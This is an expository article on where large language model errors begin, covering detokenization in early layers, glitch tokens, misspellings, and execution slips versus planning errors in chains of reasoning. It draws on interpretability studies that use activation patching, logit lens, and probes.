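# Mechanical and reasoning-level errors in large language models: finding where a failure begins and choosing the repair

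## The path from prompt to answer, and the places where it can fail

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of writing to predict the next small piece of a text. A chat program produces an answer by repeating that prediction until the text is complete. A wrong answer can have several causes. The first few layers of the network may have failed to put the fragments of a word or a number together. The model may have made one copying or arithmetic mistake in otherwise good working. Or it may have started with the wrong approach and carried it out without error. These faults call for different repairs, and the final answer alone is rarely enough to show which one occurred.

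### One word problem from start to finish

Take a problem of the kind that Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, generated by the thousand: Mia has 5 apples and buys 3 more; how many apples does she have? ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer.)

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary, so the network receives numbers rather than letters. Common words are usually a single token, and rarer words are split into several. For example, the tokenizer for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues,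 2026). *PatchLens* describes a browser tool that lets people without technical training look inside such models.

Each token number then selects a vector, the token's embedding. In Llama 2-7B, a small and much-studied model, the embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers that passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into each position in the text only from that position and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the position's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation.

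Somewhere in this stack, the model has to turn "buys" into an addition. Cheng and colleagues traced this process in Llama-3 8B at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Around layers 13 and 14, attention brings in the operator, something like "plus". The numbers 5 and 3 arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs add them from layer 18 onward. The model therefore sets up the problem and then calculates, all within one pass and before it writes a word. These layer numbers come from this model on problems of one or two steps, and may well differ for other models or longer problems.

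After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the rule picks "8", the program appends "8" to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating the process until the model produces an end marker. If the user asks the model to show its working, it generates each token of "5 + 3 = 8" in the same way.

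*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides this pipeline into seven stores: the raw input, the token history, the tokenization rules, the model's parameters, its working activations, the scores with the chosen token, and the text on the screen. Boman grants that the divisions are somewhat arbitrary, but they fall where an engineer could in principle observe or change something. Later passes work from the token history, and the text on the screen is only a rendering of it. Separating the two corrects a common picture of chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model looks back at.

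### Layer and position

A model computes a column of activations for every token it writes. Each activation has a layer, counted upwards through the network, and a position, counted along the text, so "early" can refer to either one. The first layer acts in the same way on every token, from the first token of the prompt to the last token of a long chain of reasoning, so a failure early in the network can occur on the final line of the reasoning. A bad plan in the opening sentence is early in the reasoning but may come from the middle or upper layers.

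*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) is a theoretical paper on what transformers (the network design described above) can do without a chain of thought. It explains that within one pass, each state draws only on the layer below it, so a model with L layers can carry out at most L steps in sequence. A longer prompt adds states to each layer but doesn't add steps. To get more steps, the model has to write a token and read it back as input, and writing T tokens takes T passes in sequence.

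In the apple problem, the sum forms at layer 18 or above, so it cannot reach layer 5 at any later position unless the model writes "8" down. This is also why a written error can do lasting damage. If the model writes "7", every later pass has that "7" in its input, even though the upper layers can still draw on the older activations.

### Three classes of error

A mechanical error begins in the early layers, where the model turns tokens into representations of words, numbers or characters. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, produced one on purpose by giving Llama 2-7B the word "advanced" split at different points. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted almost the same continuations as after the whole word, including "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it had taken the final "d" for the start of a new word such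 as "draft" or "diet". The letters were the same both times, but with the second split the model failed at detokenization, the assembly of word pieces into one representation of the word. The case is artificial because the tokenizer normally keeps "advanced" whole, but it often splits less common words.

An execution slip is a wrong copy, lookup or calculation at one point in an otherwise sound chain of reasoning. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examines models that work through a computer program step by step to predict its output. In one short exercise, Google's Gemini gave a wrong result because it made an arithmetic error at iteration 3 of the program.

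A reasoning-level error is a fault in the course the chain of reasoning takes, such as a wrong plan, an invalid inference, or an early commitment to a wrong path. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes models that must list every arrangement of a set of items but stop after listing some of them. Each arrangement listed may be correct, but the model had no procedure that would have covered them all.

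Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction for human errors. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, distinguished slips of execution, such as a doctor writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, from mistakes of planning, such as applying the wrong dosage formula. The parallel is loose because we can't compare a model's output with an intention, only, at best, with a plan that it has written down.

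Nobody has standardized such labels for language models. Song and Han (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sort failures by type of reasoning: embodied, informal or formal. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) uses five categories, and *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses three: errors in breaking a task down, in solving the parts and in summing up. The latter attributes over 80% of failures to errors in solving the parts. That figure would be hard to carry over to another scheme, since it depends on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. Lu and colleagues, for instance, use "evaluation error" both for misjudging a situation and so choosing the wrong next move, and for carrying out a correct move badly, which the classes above treat separately.

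A person or model reading a response can identify the mistake in the text, but cannot see whether layer 1 or layer 18 was responsible. This is a further limitation of the five-category scheme, for which the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each wrong response and assign one label for the most critical mistake.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that a prompt mentions 4,817 apples and the model's first line of working has 4,871. This misreading may be mechanical, if the early layers never joined the pieces of the number properly. If they did, attention may have fetched the digits in the wrong order when the model wrote them out, which would make the error a slip of copying. In Reason's classification, the human equivalent is a slip either way; one of his examples is a train driver who sees a red signal as green because he expects green. An error belongs to the third class if the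 model uses the price of the apples instead of their number because it has misunderstood the question. In that case it may have read both figures correctly, and the fault is in its plan.

Suppose that the prompt was fine, but step 11 of a long chain ends with 4,817 and step 12 begins with 4,871. If the plan is sound, this is an execution slip, though people may call it a reasoning error because it occurs deep in the reasoning. It may also be mechanical. The digits written at step 11 re-enter the network as tokens, and the early layers must assemble them like any others. If that assembly fails, the error is mechanical, even at this late position. Lu and colleagues describe another possibility, state staleness, in which the model keeps using a value that an earlier step has already replaced. The model then copies a value accurately but has looked up the wrong one, so this is also an execution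 slip, unless the plan never provided for the update.

In both cases the output contains the same two transposed digits. To choose between the labels, we need to know what change would have produced the correct digits.

### Origin and stage sensitivity

The origin of an error is the earliest stage, layer or step at which a specified change would have prevented it. The symptom is the place where the error becomes visible, which can be far from the origin. For example, Cheng and colleagues took a model that was working on 5 + 3 and replaced one of its middle-layer activations with one from a different problem, which called for x − y. The prediction changed from 8 to 2. The arithmetic was correct, since 5 − 3 is 2. The fault was in the operation the model had set up several layers before the calculation, though someone who saw only the output might suspect bad arithmetic.

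The word "specified" matters in that definition. Without some limit on the changes, every origin would collapse into the prompt, since adding "the answer is 8" to the prompt prevents almost any error. A useful change leaves the task as it was and alters one thing about how the model handles it. Boman names four places to intervene, which for the apple problem would look like this:

- Give the model the same text in a different but valid division into tokens.
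- Replace or switch off one activation at a named layer and position.
- Keep the scores as they are and change the decoding rule, say from sampling to greedy.
- Insert, delete or corrupt a line of the written working before the final answer.

After the change, everything downstream runs again. Boman then compares error rates over a set of problems and calls a system sensitive at stage j if the difference is not zero:

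Δ_j = E[error] − E[error after intervention j]

Here E is the average over the problems, and over repeated samples when decoding is random. If a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong, and 28 wrong after a change to how the tokenizer splits numbers, then Δ for that change is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12. Boman reports no experiments, so the formula is a proposal for how to state such claims, and its usefulness will depend on the tests people build with it.

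A positive Δ shows that the change helps. It does not prove that stage j is the one root cause, and Boman is explicit about this. The stages interact, and any change upstream alters every state downstream, so a change in one place can make up for a weakness in another. Cheng and colleagues supply figures that illustrate the point. They compared four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with and without a written chain of thought. With the chain, accuracy on complete word problems rose by 62.8 percentage points on average. In Boman's terms, that is a Δ of about 0.63 for an intervention on the written trace. But the trace cannot have been the seat of the original fault, because without the chain there was no trace. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the chain raised accuracy on bare arithmetic by 58.7 points and on setting the problem up with symbols by only 6.7. The weakness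 was mostly in calculating within a single pass, and writing things down got round it. (They add that leaked test problems may account for some of the gain on the complete problems.)

Δ is a net figure, so 0.12 could mean that 12 answers in 100 were corrected, or that 20 were corrected and 8 that had been right became wrong. It also describes a set of problems, whereas an origin belongs to a single error, so diagnosing one wrong answer requires rerunning that answer. A Δ of zero does not rule out a fault in a stage, because when two faults would each spoil the answer on their own, fixing only one of them changes nothing.

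### Three ways of looking inside

Anyone who can send a model text can change its prompt, and often its written reasoning too. A researcher needs the model's weights to read or alter its activations, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small open-weight models. Researchers mainly use three methods.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, using two prompts that differ in one respect. Cheng and colleagues used pairs of problems in which someone "buys" 3 of a thing or "eats" 3 of it, so the answer is 5 + 3 = 8 in one and 5 − 3 = 2 in the other. They ran the "buys" problem and saved its activations. They ran the "eats" problem for comparison, then ran it again and replaced a single activation, at one layer and the last position, with the matching one from the "buys" run. If the output moves from 2 towards 8, the activation carried information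 that separates adding from subtracting. They scored the movement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and repeated the experiment layer by layer. In a further test, they patched activations from 5 + 3 into a run on 11 − 7, so the numbers differed as well. The probability of 18, the answer to 11 + 7, was highest when they patched layer 14, which shows that the operator had transferred without the numbers. When they patched layer 18, the finished answer, 8, transferred. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch affects what the result shows. If a good activation rescues a failing run, it was sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas if a bad activation ruins a good run, the original was necessary. In either direction, patching can trace only information that differs between the two prompts.

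The logit lens reads an activation without changing anything. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer, to score candidates for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens that score highest. Using a closely related method, Cheng and colleagues found that, at the last position, words such as "add" gained strength before the numbers and the answer did. These readings need careful interpretation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the reading at layer 20 for the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third. A token that leads at one layer may lose its place at a later layer, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

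A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be correct. They collect activations from many runs, label each with the property, and fit the classifier, which is often a single direction in the space of activations. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on early-layer activations of split words to predict whether the model would end up with a good representation of the whole word. Its AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in natural text. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. A high score shows that the activation contains the information, and patching can test whether later layers use it. Before fitting their probe, Busigin and Pinter patched one component at a time in pairs of split words. They found that the attention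 output of layer 1 had the largest effect when the words differed in their first piece, and they used the patching results to decide at what depth to fit the probe.

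## How early layers build words from tokens, and how this fails

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs according to rules learned from a large body of writing. Rarer words can remain split, and the splits need not match their prefixes, roots and suffixes. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may reach a model as "un", "h" and "appiness". The model's layers then have to combine these pieces into a word.

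The stages-of-inference hypothesis, which Lad and colleagues put forward in 2024, makes this the first of four jobs. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, summarize the hypothesis as follows:

- The early layers use nearby text to turn tokens into words and other entities (detokenization).
- The early middle layers bring in the wider context (feature engineering).
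- The late middle layers convert the result into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling).
- The last layers remove noise and refine the probabilities (residual sharpening).

The scheme only roughly describes what each group of layers does, and the boundaries differ from model to model. But it explains why a failure in the early layers can be so damaging, since the later layers work from the early layers' output.

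### Measuring whether a word came together

To tell whether detokenization has worked, a researcher needs to know what the model should have arrived at. Busigin and Pinter got this reference by starting from English words that the tokenizer keeps whole. They ran "table" through Llama 2-7B once as a single token and once as "ta" + "ble", then compared the two residual streams at the last position. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of those two vectors a and b:

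cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer of the network. They take the reading at layer 30 of 32 because the final layer reshapes the vector for predicting the next token.

Two splits of the same word can turn out very differently, as "advanced" did when a cut before the final "d" led the model to treat that letter as the start of a new word. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on such differences. It is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they move apart, and for the successful split, "ad" + "vanced", it was only 0.05. Busigin and Pinter give further examples, chosen from the words whose best and worst splits were furthest apart:

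| Input | Canonicity | KL divergence from the whole word | Three most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shown" | reference | reference | in, on, below |
| "sh" + "own" | 0.96 | 0.06 | in, on, below |
| "show" + "n" | 0.29 | 4.51 | ights, roll, eth |
| "median" | reference | reference | household, income, sal |
| "med" + "ian" | 0.92 | 0.31 | et, income, of |
| "media" + "n" | 0.26 | 5.85 | ation, in, ama |

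After "show" + "n", the top prediction would complete "nights", and after "media" + "n" it would complete "nation". In both cases the model predicts the next token as if the word began at "n" rather than at the earlier token.

Canonicity is strongly but imperfectly related to behaviour. The model's top prediction matched that for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. A low score therefore need not mean that the model has lost the word's meaning. Canonicity is measured against the model's own state for the whole word, and Busigin and Pinter grant that a different state might serve the later layers just as well. The row for "med" + "ian" shows the opposite mismatch, with high canonicity but only two of the model's five leading predictions agreeing with those for "median".

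### What attention and the MLP each contribute

Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of split words in which one split succeeded and the other failed. In 6,409 pairs, the words shared their last piece. For example, "po" + "or" reconstructs "poor" well (canonicity 0.91), but "err" + "or" reconstructs "error" badly (0.48). The final position holds "or" both times, so any difference there must have come from the first piece, and only attention can carry that information to the final position. In another 6,254 pairs, the words shared their first piece, as "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51) share "fo". Attention has almost the same information to carry in both of these words, so the difference lies in what the model does with the last piece.

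For each pair, they patched one activation from the successful run into the failed one and measured how close the failed run's late-layer state then came to the successful run's word. Patching from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" should therefore push the result towards "poor", not towards "error". They report the share of the distance covered:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

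Each score here is a similarity to the successful run's whole word. The unpatched failed runs averaged about 0.43 and the successful runs about 0.95. In the pairs with a shared ending, patching the output of layer 1 attention at the last position closed 53% of the gap, which raised the similarity to 0.43 + 0.53 × (0.95 − 0.43), or about 0.71. Patching any earlier component had no effect, because the last position had not yet received any information from the first position.

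Busigin and Pinter tested whether the effect had much to do with building words, since attention reads from preceding words all the time. They ran the same intervention on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a version of the measure that suits both cases. The intervention closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words.

In the pairs with a shared beginning, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they cannot be added. Attention in layer 1 therefore carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP in the same layer then combines it with the piece already there.

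The patches also changed the model's predictions. The attention patch raised the share of runs whose top prediction matched the one for the whole word from 3.5% to 27.6%. The share was 60.4% for successful splits, so the patch closed less than half of the gap. Patching in an activation from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%.

The attention in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each selecting separately which positions to read. Three heads in layer 1 carried most of the information, together closing 39% of the gap; head 27 alone closed 17%. Their output was only very slightly aligned with the embedding of the whole word, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053. So attention adds a small adjustment that depends on the first piece, rather than a finished word. The MLP contributes more. When Busigin and Pinter set its output at the last position to zero, canonicity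 fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP did comparable damage, while removing an MLP beyond layer 3 made almost no difference.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to build. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last position, layer by layer, to find the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. That was layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The distance from the differing piece to the last position also matters. When two three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, layer 3 was enough.

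The intermediate pieces help to pass the signal along. Corrupting the state at one of them lowered canonicity at the end of the word, but only within a window of two or three layers, which came about one layer later for each successive piece. Corrupting all of them together did more harm than the sum of the separate effects, by a factor of 1.6 in five-piece words. Apparently each piece can partly compensate when another is corrupted, which would explain why a fourth, fifth or sixth piece each requires less than one extra layer.

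The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which came from eight families and had 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The layers at which they occurred varied with positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. GPT-2 and other older models add a learned vector for each position number. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, instead rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. For two-piece words, the six rotary models closed 80% of the gap by layer 1, 2 or 3, while the five models with learned positions took until layers 5 to 10. BLOOM-7B1 uses a third scheme, ALiBi, which penalizes attention in proportion to distance. It closed 80% of the gap at layer 5 for two-piece words, but not until layer 17 for four-piece words.

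Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with direct access to distance can find the preceding piece in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first work out which position comes just before. Size, width, training data and type of tokenizer don't separate the two groups, which supports positional encoding as the explanation, but the twelve models differ in many ways at once, so the comparison isn't controlled. The closest match is between GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share their training data and tokenizer. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. However, GPT-J is more than four times as large, and the GPT-Neo pairs could differ by as little as 0.05 in canonicity, so its percentages are based on a much smaller gap.

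### Reading the outcome at layer 2

If the work is mostly done by layer 2, the activation there should already show whether it succeeded. Busigin and Pinter's probe tests this with very little machinery. They ranked split words by canonicity, took the top and bottom fifths, and averaged the layer 2 activations of each group. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

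To score a new word, they projected its activation onto d. This projection gave the AUROC of 0.94 and the AUROC of 0.97 for split words placed in Wikipedia sentences. When they shuffled the labels, the score dropped to chance. A direction fitted only on isolated words reached an AUROC of 0.91 on different words in sentences, so the probe had not simply memorized its vocabulary. Across the twelve models, AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

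These scores measure how well the probe separates clear successes from clear failures, because the test left out the middle 60% of words. A warning system in real use would have to judge those words too, and would probably do worse. The probe is still useful because it gives a reading after three of 32 layers, before the model has produced any output.

### Words that have no single token

All these results come from words that the tokenizer can represent as one token, because canonicity needs the whole word as a reference. The splits tested would therefore almost never occur in ordinary use. The tokenizer always splits rare words, technical terms and many names, and detokenization matters most for these. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them. They also tested only English words, so applying their account to a number such as 4,817 is an extrapolation.

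Kaplan and colleagues could test words that naturally come in several pieces, because they used a different criterion. They took the activation at a word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the original pieces. With activations from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2-7B, it did so for 64% of the words. The model had never received such a vector as an input, yet it could use it as if it were the word's own embedding. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. (One could use these vectors to add words to the vocabulary, which is a matter of repair.)

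For 22.6% of the words, no layer gave an activation from which the model could repeat the word. Kaplan and colleagues think these words may be missing from the inner lexicon, which would make them candidates for mechanical errors. But the model might also spread such a word over several positions and handle it well enough, and the test would miss this. Nobody has shown that the model makes more mistakes on questions about these words.

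A further experiment supports the idea that the model represents whole words and not merely familiar strings. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling pieces of real words while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the model's activations distinguished real words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% when the classifier used the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the word is still incomplete.

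### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan and colleagues argue that attention first gathers a word's pieces at the position of the last piece, and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word. They tested this on words such as "eating", split into "eat" + "ing". Using a version of the logit lens, they found the MLP outputs that already resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers, and removed them. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

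That test is partly circular because it uses the same method to choose which outputs to remove and to evaluate the result. A second test avoids this problem by measuring whether the model answers questions correctly. The model named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was whole and 88% when it was in two pieces. Removing random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing those that carried the country's name reduced it to 41%. The outputs that carry the name therefore affect how well the model can use the word.

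Busigin and Pinter agree about the order, attention first and then the MLP, but they dispute that the MLP retrieves words. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, then declined. They expected a jump if the MLP either looked up the word or failed to, so they take the smooth curve to rule out discrete retrieval. That inference seems too strong. A vector fetched from a table would also change the residual stream gradually if its strength were increased gradually, so the curve reflects the effect of the output more than how the MLP computed it. Varying the MLP's input would be a more direct test. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that a word's representation combines several vectors and may come from more than one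 layer.

The accounts also differ on timing. Busigin and Pinter place most of the processing of a two-piece word in the first three layers. Kaplan and colleagues could usually decode a word after three to five layers, but some words took up to 15, and the success rate for artificially split words peaked around layer 15. Much of this difference probably comes from the measurements. A patch at layer 2 succeeds if the activation contains enough for the remaining layers to complete the word. The logit lens succeeds only once the activation resembles the finished word, which can happen much later. The earlier figure is more relevant to diagnosis because it shows where a failure can begin.

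Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, approached the first step from another side. They studied the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and worked from its weights without running any text through it. In a simplified form that leaves the model's attention weights unchanged, the score that position i gives to an earlier position j in the first layer is

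score(i, j) = x_i W x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ, with x = (e + p) / σ

Here e is the token's embedding, p is the learned vector for its position, σ rescales the sum, and W and b come from the attention head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which separate the influence of the tokens from that of their positions. The term e_i W e_jᵀ measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of position. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the second token as "iens" and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest scores went to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top-scoring tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Over all tokens, the term ranked common two-token sequences above others with an average AUROC of 0.88 in this head. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so the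 head attends most to tokens that are nearby and often form a sequence with the current one.

This shows that the first layer is set up to find the right piece, but not that it completes the word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the residual stream closed only 2.3% of the gap at layer 1 and did not reach 80% until layer 7. The two findings would be consistent if GPT-2 starts linking the pieces in the first layer and takes several more to combine them, though the models differ in size. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that their analysis does not include a switch to turn off the search for a partner when a word is already whole. Kaplan and colleagues saw signs of such a switch in Llama 2-7B. The last piece of a two-piece word attended to the preceding token much more than a whole word did in the first few layers, but less in later layers.

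### Under-trained tokens

A model can also mishandle a word that is a single token. Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, so its vocabulary may contain tokens that rarely appear in the training text. The model then has little chance to learn useful embeddings for them, and detokenization cannot help because there are no pieces to combine. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo developed a way to detect these under-trained tokens, often called glitch tokens, and found them in a wide range of models. The title refers to SolidGoldMagikarp, a token notorious for causing strange behaviour.

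*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to their appearing too rarely in training to form stable embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained with a different tokenizer. Both vocabularies include dummy tokens that never occur in the training text, and real tokens whose embeddings are close to the dummies' average are suspected of being undertrained. The tokenizer that used multi-word units for the last tenth of its vocabulary left far fewer suspected tokens than ordinary byte-pair encoding did.

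Glitch tokens persist in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and tests every token in the vocabularies of ten open-weight models. Each model was asked to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task. This criterion is much broader than "under-trained", because a model may know a word well and still be unable to count its letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 22,026 of 128,256 tokens failed at least one task, but only 11,733, or about 9%, failed repetition. Even the smaller figure may include tokens that fail for reasons other than under-training, since they were identified by the model's behaviour and not by their frequency in the training data.

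In one example, a model asked about "fort awesome" described a library of icons. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts. Someone reading only the second answer might well mistake the failure for a gap in the model's knowledge.

Tang and colleagues can show that the fault lies with the token because they changed the token but not the text. For each glitch token, they searched for other tokens that spell the same string and substituted those. This repaired 85.1% of the failures on average, or 82.2% counting only tokens that had failed the repetition task. The second figure matters because splitting a token into smaller pieces might make spelling and counting easier even if the token was well trained. In Boman's scheme, the substitution is a change at the tokenization stage, and the fall in errors is that stage's sensitivity.

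In a cruder version of the experiment, Tang and colleagues deleted the rules by which the tokenizer builds glitch tokens, so that the pieces reached the model separately. In Llama-3.1-8B this repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens, but 9.7% of the tokens that had worked before now failed. "Infrastructure" failed in this way in another model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose tokenizer builds the word by way of the glitch token "rastructure". Deleting the rule for "rastructure" removed an under-trained token but created a detokenization problem, because the word now arrived in three pieces and the model failed the test on it.

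### Misspellings

A typing error changes a word's tokens as well as its letters. "Young" is one token for the models that Tsuji and colleagues studied, but "youneg" may become "you" + "neg", which have other meanings. Early layers can sometimes recover the intended word. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a character in words that Llama 2-7B normally receives as single tokens. At the best layer, the activation at the last token resembled the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, compared with more than 80% for words that they had split without changing the spelling.

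Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that repair typos. They gave models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". They used only definitions that each model could answer when the spelling was correct, then inserted a stray character into the most important word. Larger models were more accurate. With one typo, Gemma 2 scored 86% with 2 billion parameters and 95% with 27 billion.

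They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. Because a typo usually adds tokens, they needed to separate the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the extra split. They therefore also ran each sentence with correct spelling but as many pieces as the misspelled version, for example "y" + "oung". A neuron's score was its average activity on the misspelled text minus the higher of its averages on the two correct versions:

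Δ_n = s_typo − max(s_clean, s_split)

Tsuji and colleagues call the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. Gemma 2 had many of them in the early layers, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth of the network, and all the models had a good number in the middle. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers use neighbouring letters and pieces, while the middle layers use the wider sentence to work out what the writer meant.

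The evidence doesn't show that "typo neurons" deal specifically with typos. When Tsuji and colleagues switched these neurons off in the smallest Gemma 2, accuracy on misspelled text fell from 86% to 73%, whereas switching off random neurons had no such effect. But accuracy on correctly spelled text fell slightly more, from 100% to 84%. The neurons evidently do some general language processing that typos make harder. The method also can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo has disrupted. The evidence for special attention heads is even weaker. In the two larger Gemma 2 models, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the supposed typo heads. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

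If the middle and late layers help repair misspelled words, a wrong answer to a misspelled prompt is not necessarily a mechanical error. The early layers may have passed on an ambiguous fragment they could not resolve, and the later layers may have failed to use the rest of the sentence to interpret it. Correcting the spelling would prevent the error whether the early or later layers failed, so that change alone cannot show which did.

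## How steps in a chain of reasoning go wrong: slips and bad plans

A written chain of reasoning can fail at any line, even when the early layers have correctly assembled the prompt's words and numbers. The model may follow a sensible method but slip, by miscopying a number or overlooking a fact, or it may follow a method that could never have produced the right answer. The final answer seldom shows which happened, so counting slips requires reading the working or rerunning it with the slips removed.

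### How often models slip

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, automated the rerun. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level word problems, and replaced the numbers with random ones from six ranges, the highest being 1 million to 10 million. When a model got a problem wrong, they had GPT-4o translate the model's reasoning into a short Python program and then ran the program. If the program produced the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the model had made a slip; otherwise, they counted a logical error.

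GPT-4o also received a list of the numbers in the problem, so it could correct any the model had copied wrongly. It did not receive the problem itself, because with the full text it tended to repair faulty logic as well. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 of the resulting labels by hand and agreed with 197.

Four of 100 randomly sampled responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to problems with the largest numbers contained a copying error, such as writing 13,337,042 for 1,337,042. Logical errors also became more common as the numbers grew, although the problems still required the same reasoning. From the lowest number range to the highest, the logical error rate rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by about 4 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly at all in GPT-4o. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few large numbers in training. A "logical" error in this scheme does not necessarily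 mean that the model lacks the method, since it may have used the same method correctly on smaller numbers.

Slips of lookup can be far more damaging than slips of copying. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. A path always existed. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On very large networks, R1 sometimes reported that there was no path, and sometimes gave a path that was wrong. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces of each kind:

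| Mistake in the trace | 20 "no path" answers | 20 wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a necessary link at an intermediate point | 15 | 13 |
| Misses one of two links leaving the starting point | 5 | 3 |
| Invents a link | 2 | 16 |

Of the 20 wrong paths, 11 involved both an omitted and an invented link. In one trace, R1 wrote down a link, checked whether it was in the list, and wrongly concluded that it was not. After losing the right branch in this way, R1 usually searched the wrong branch correctly. Its conclusion that there was no path then followed from an incomplete list, so a reader could find no mistake in the last lines of the trace.

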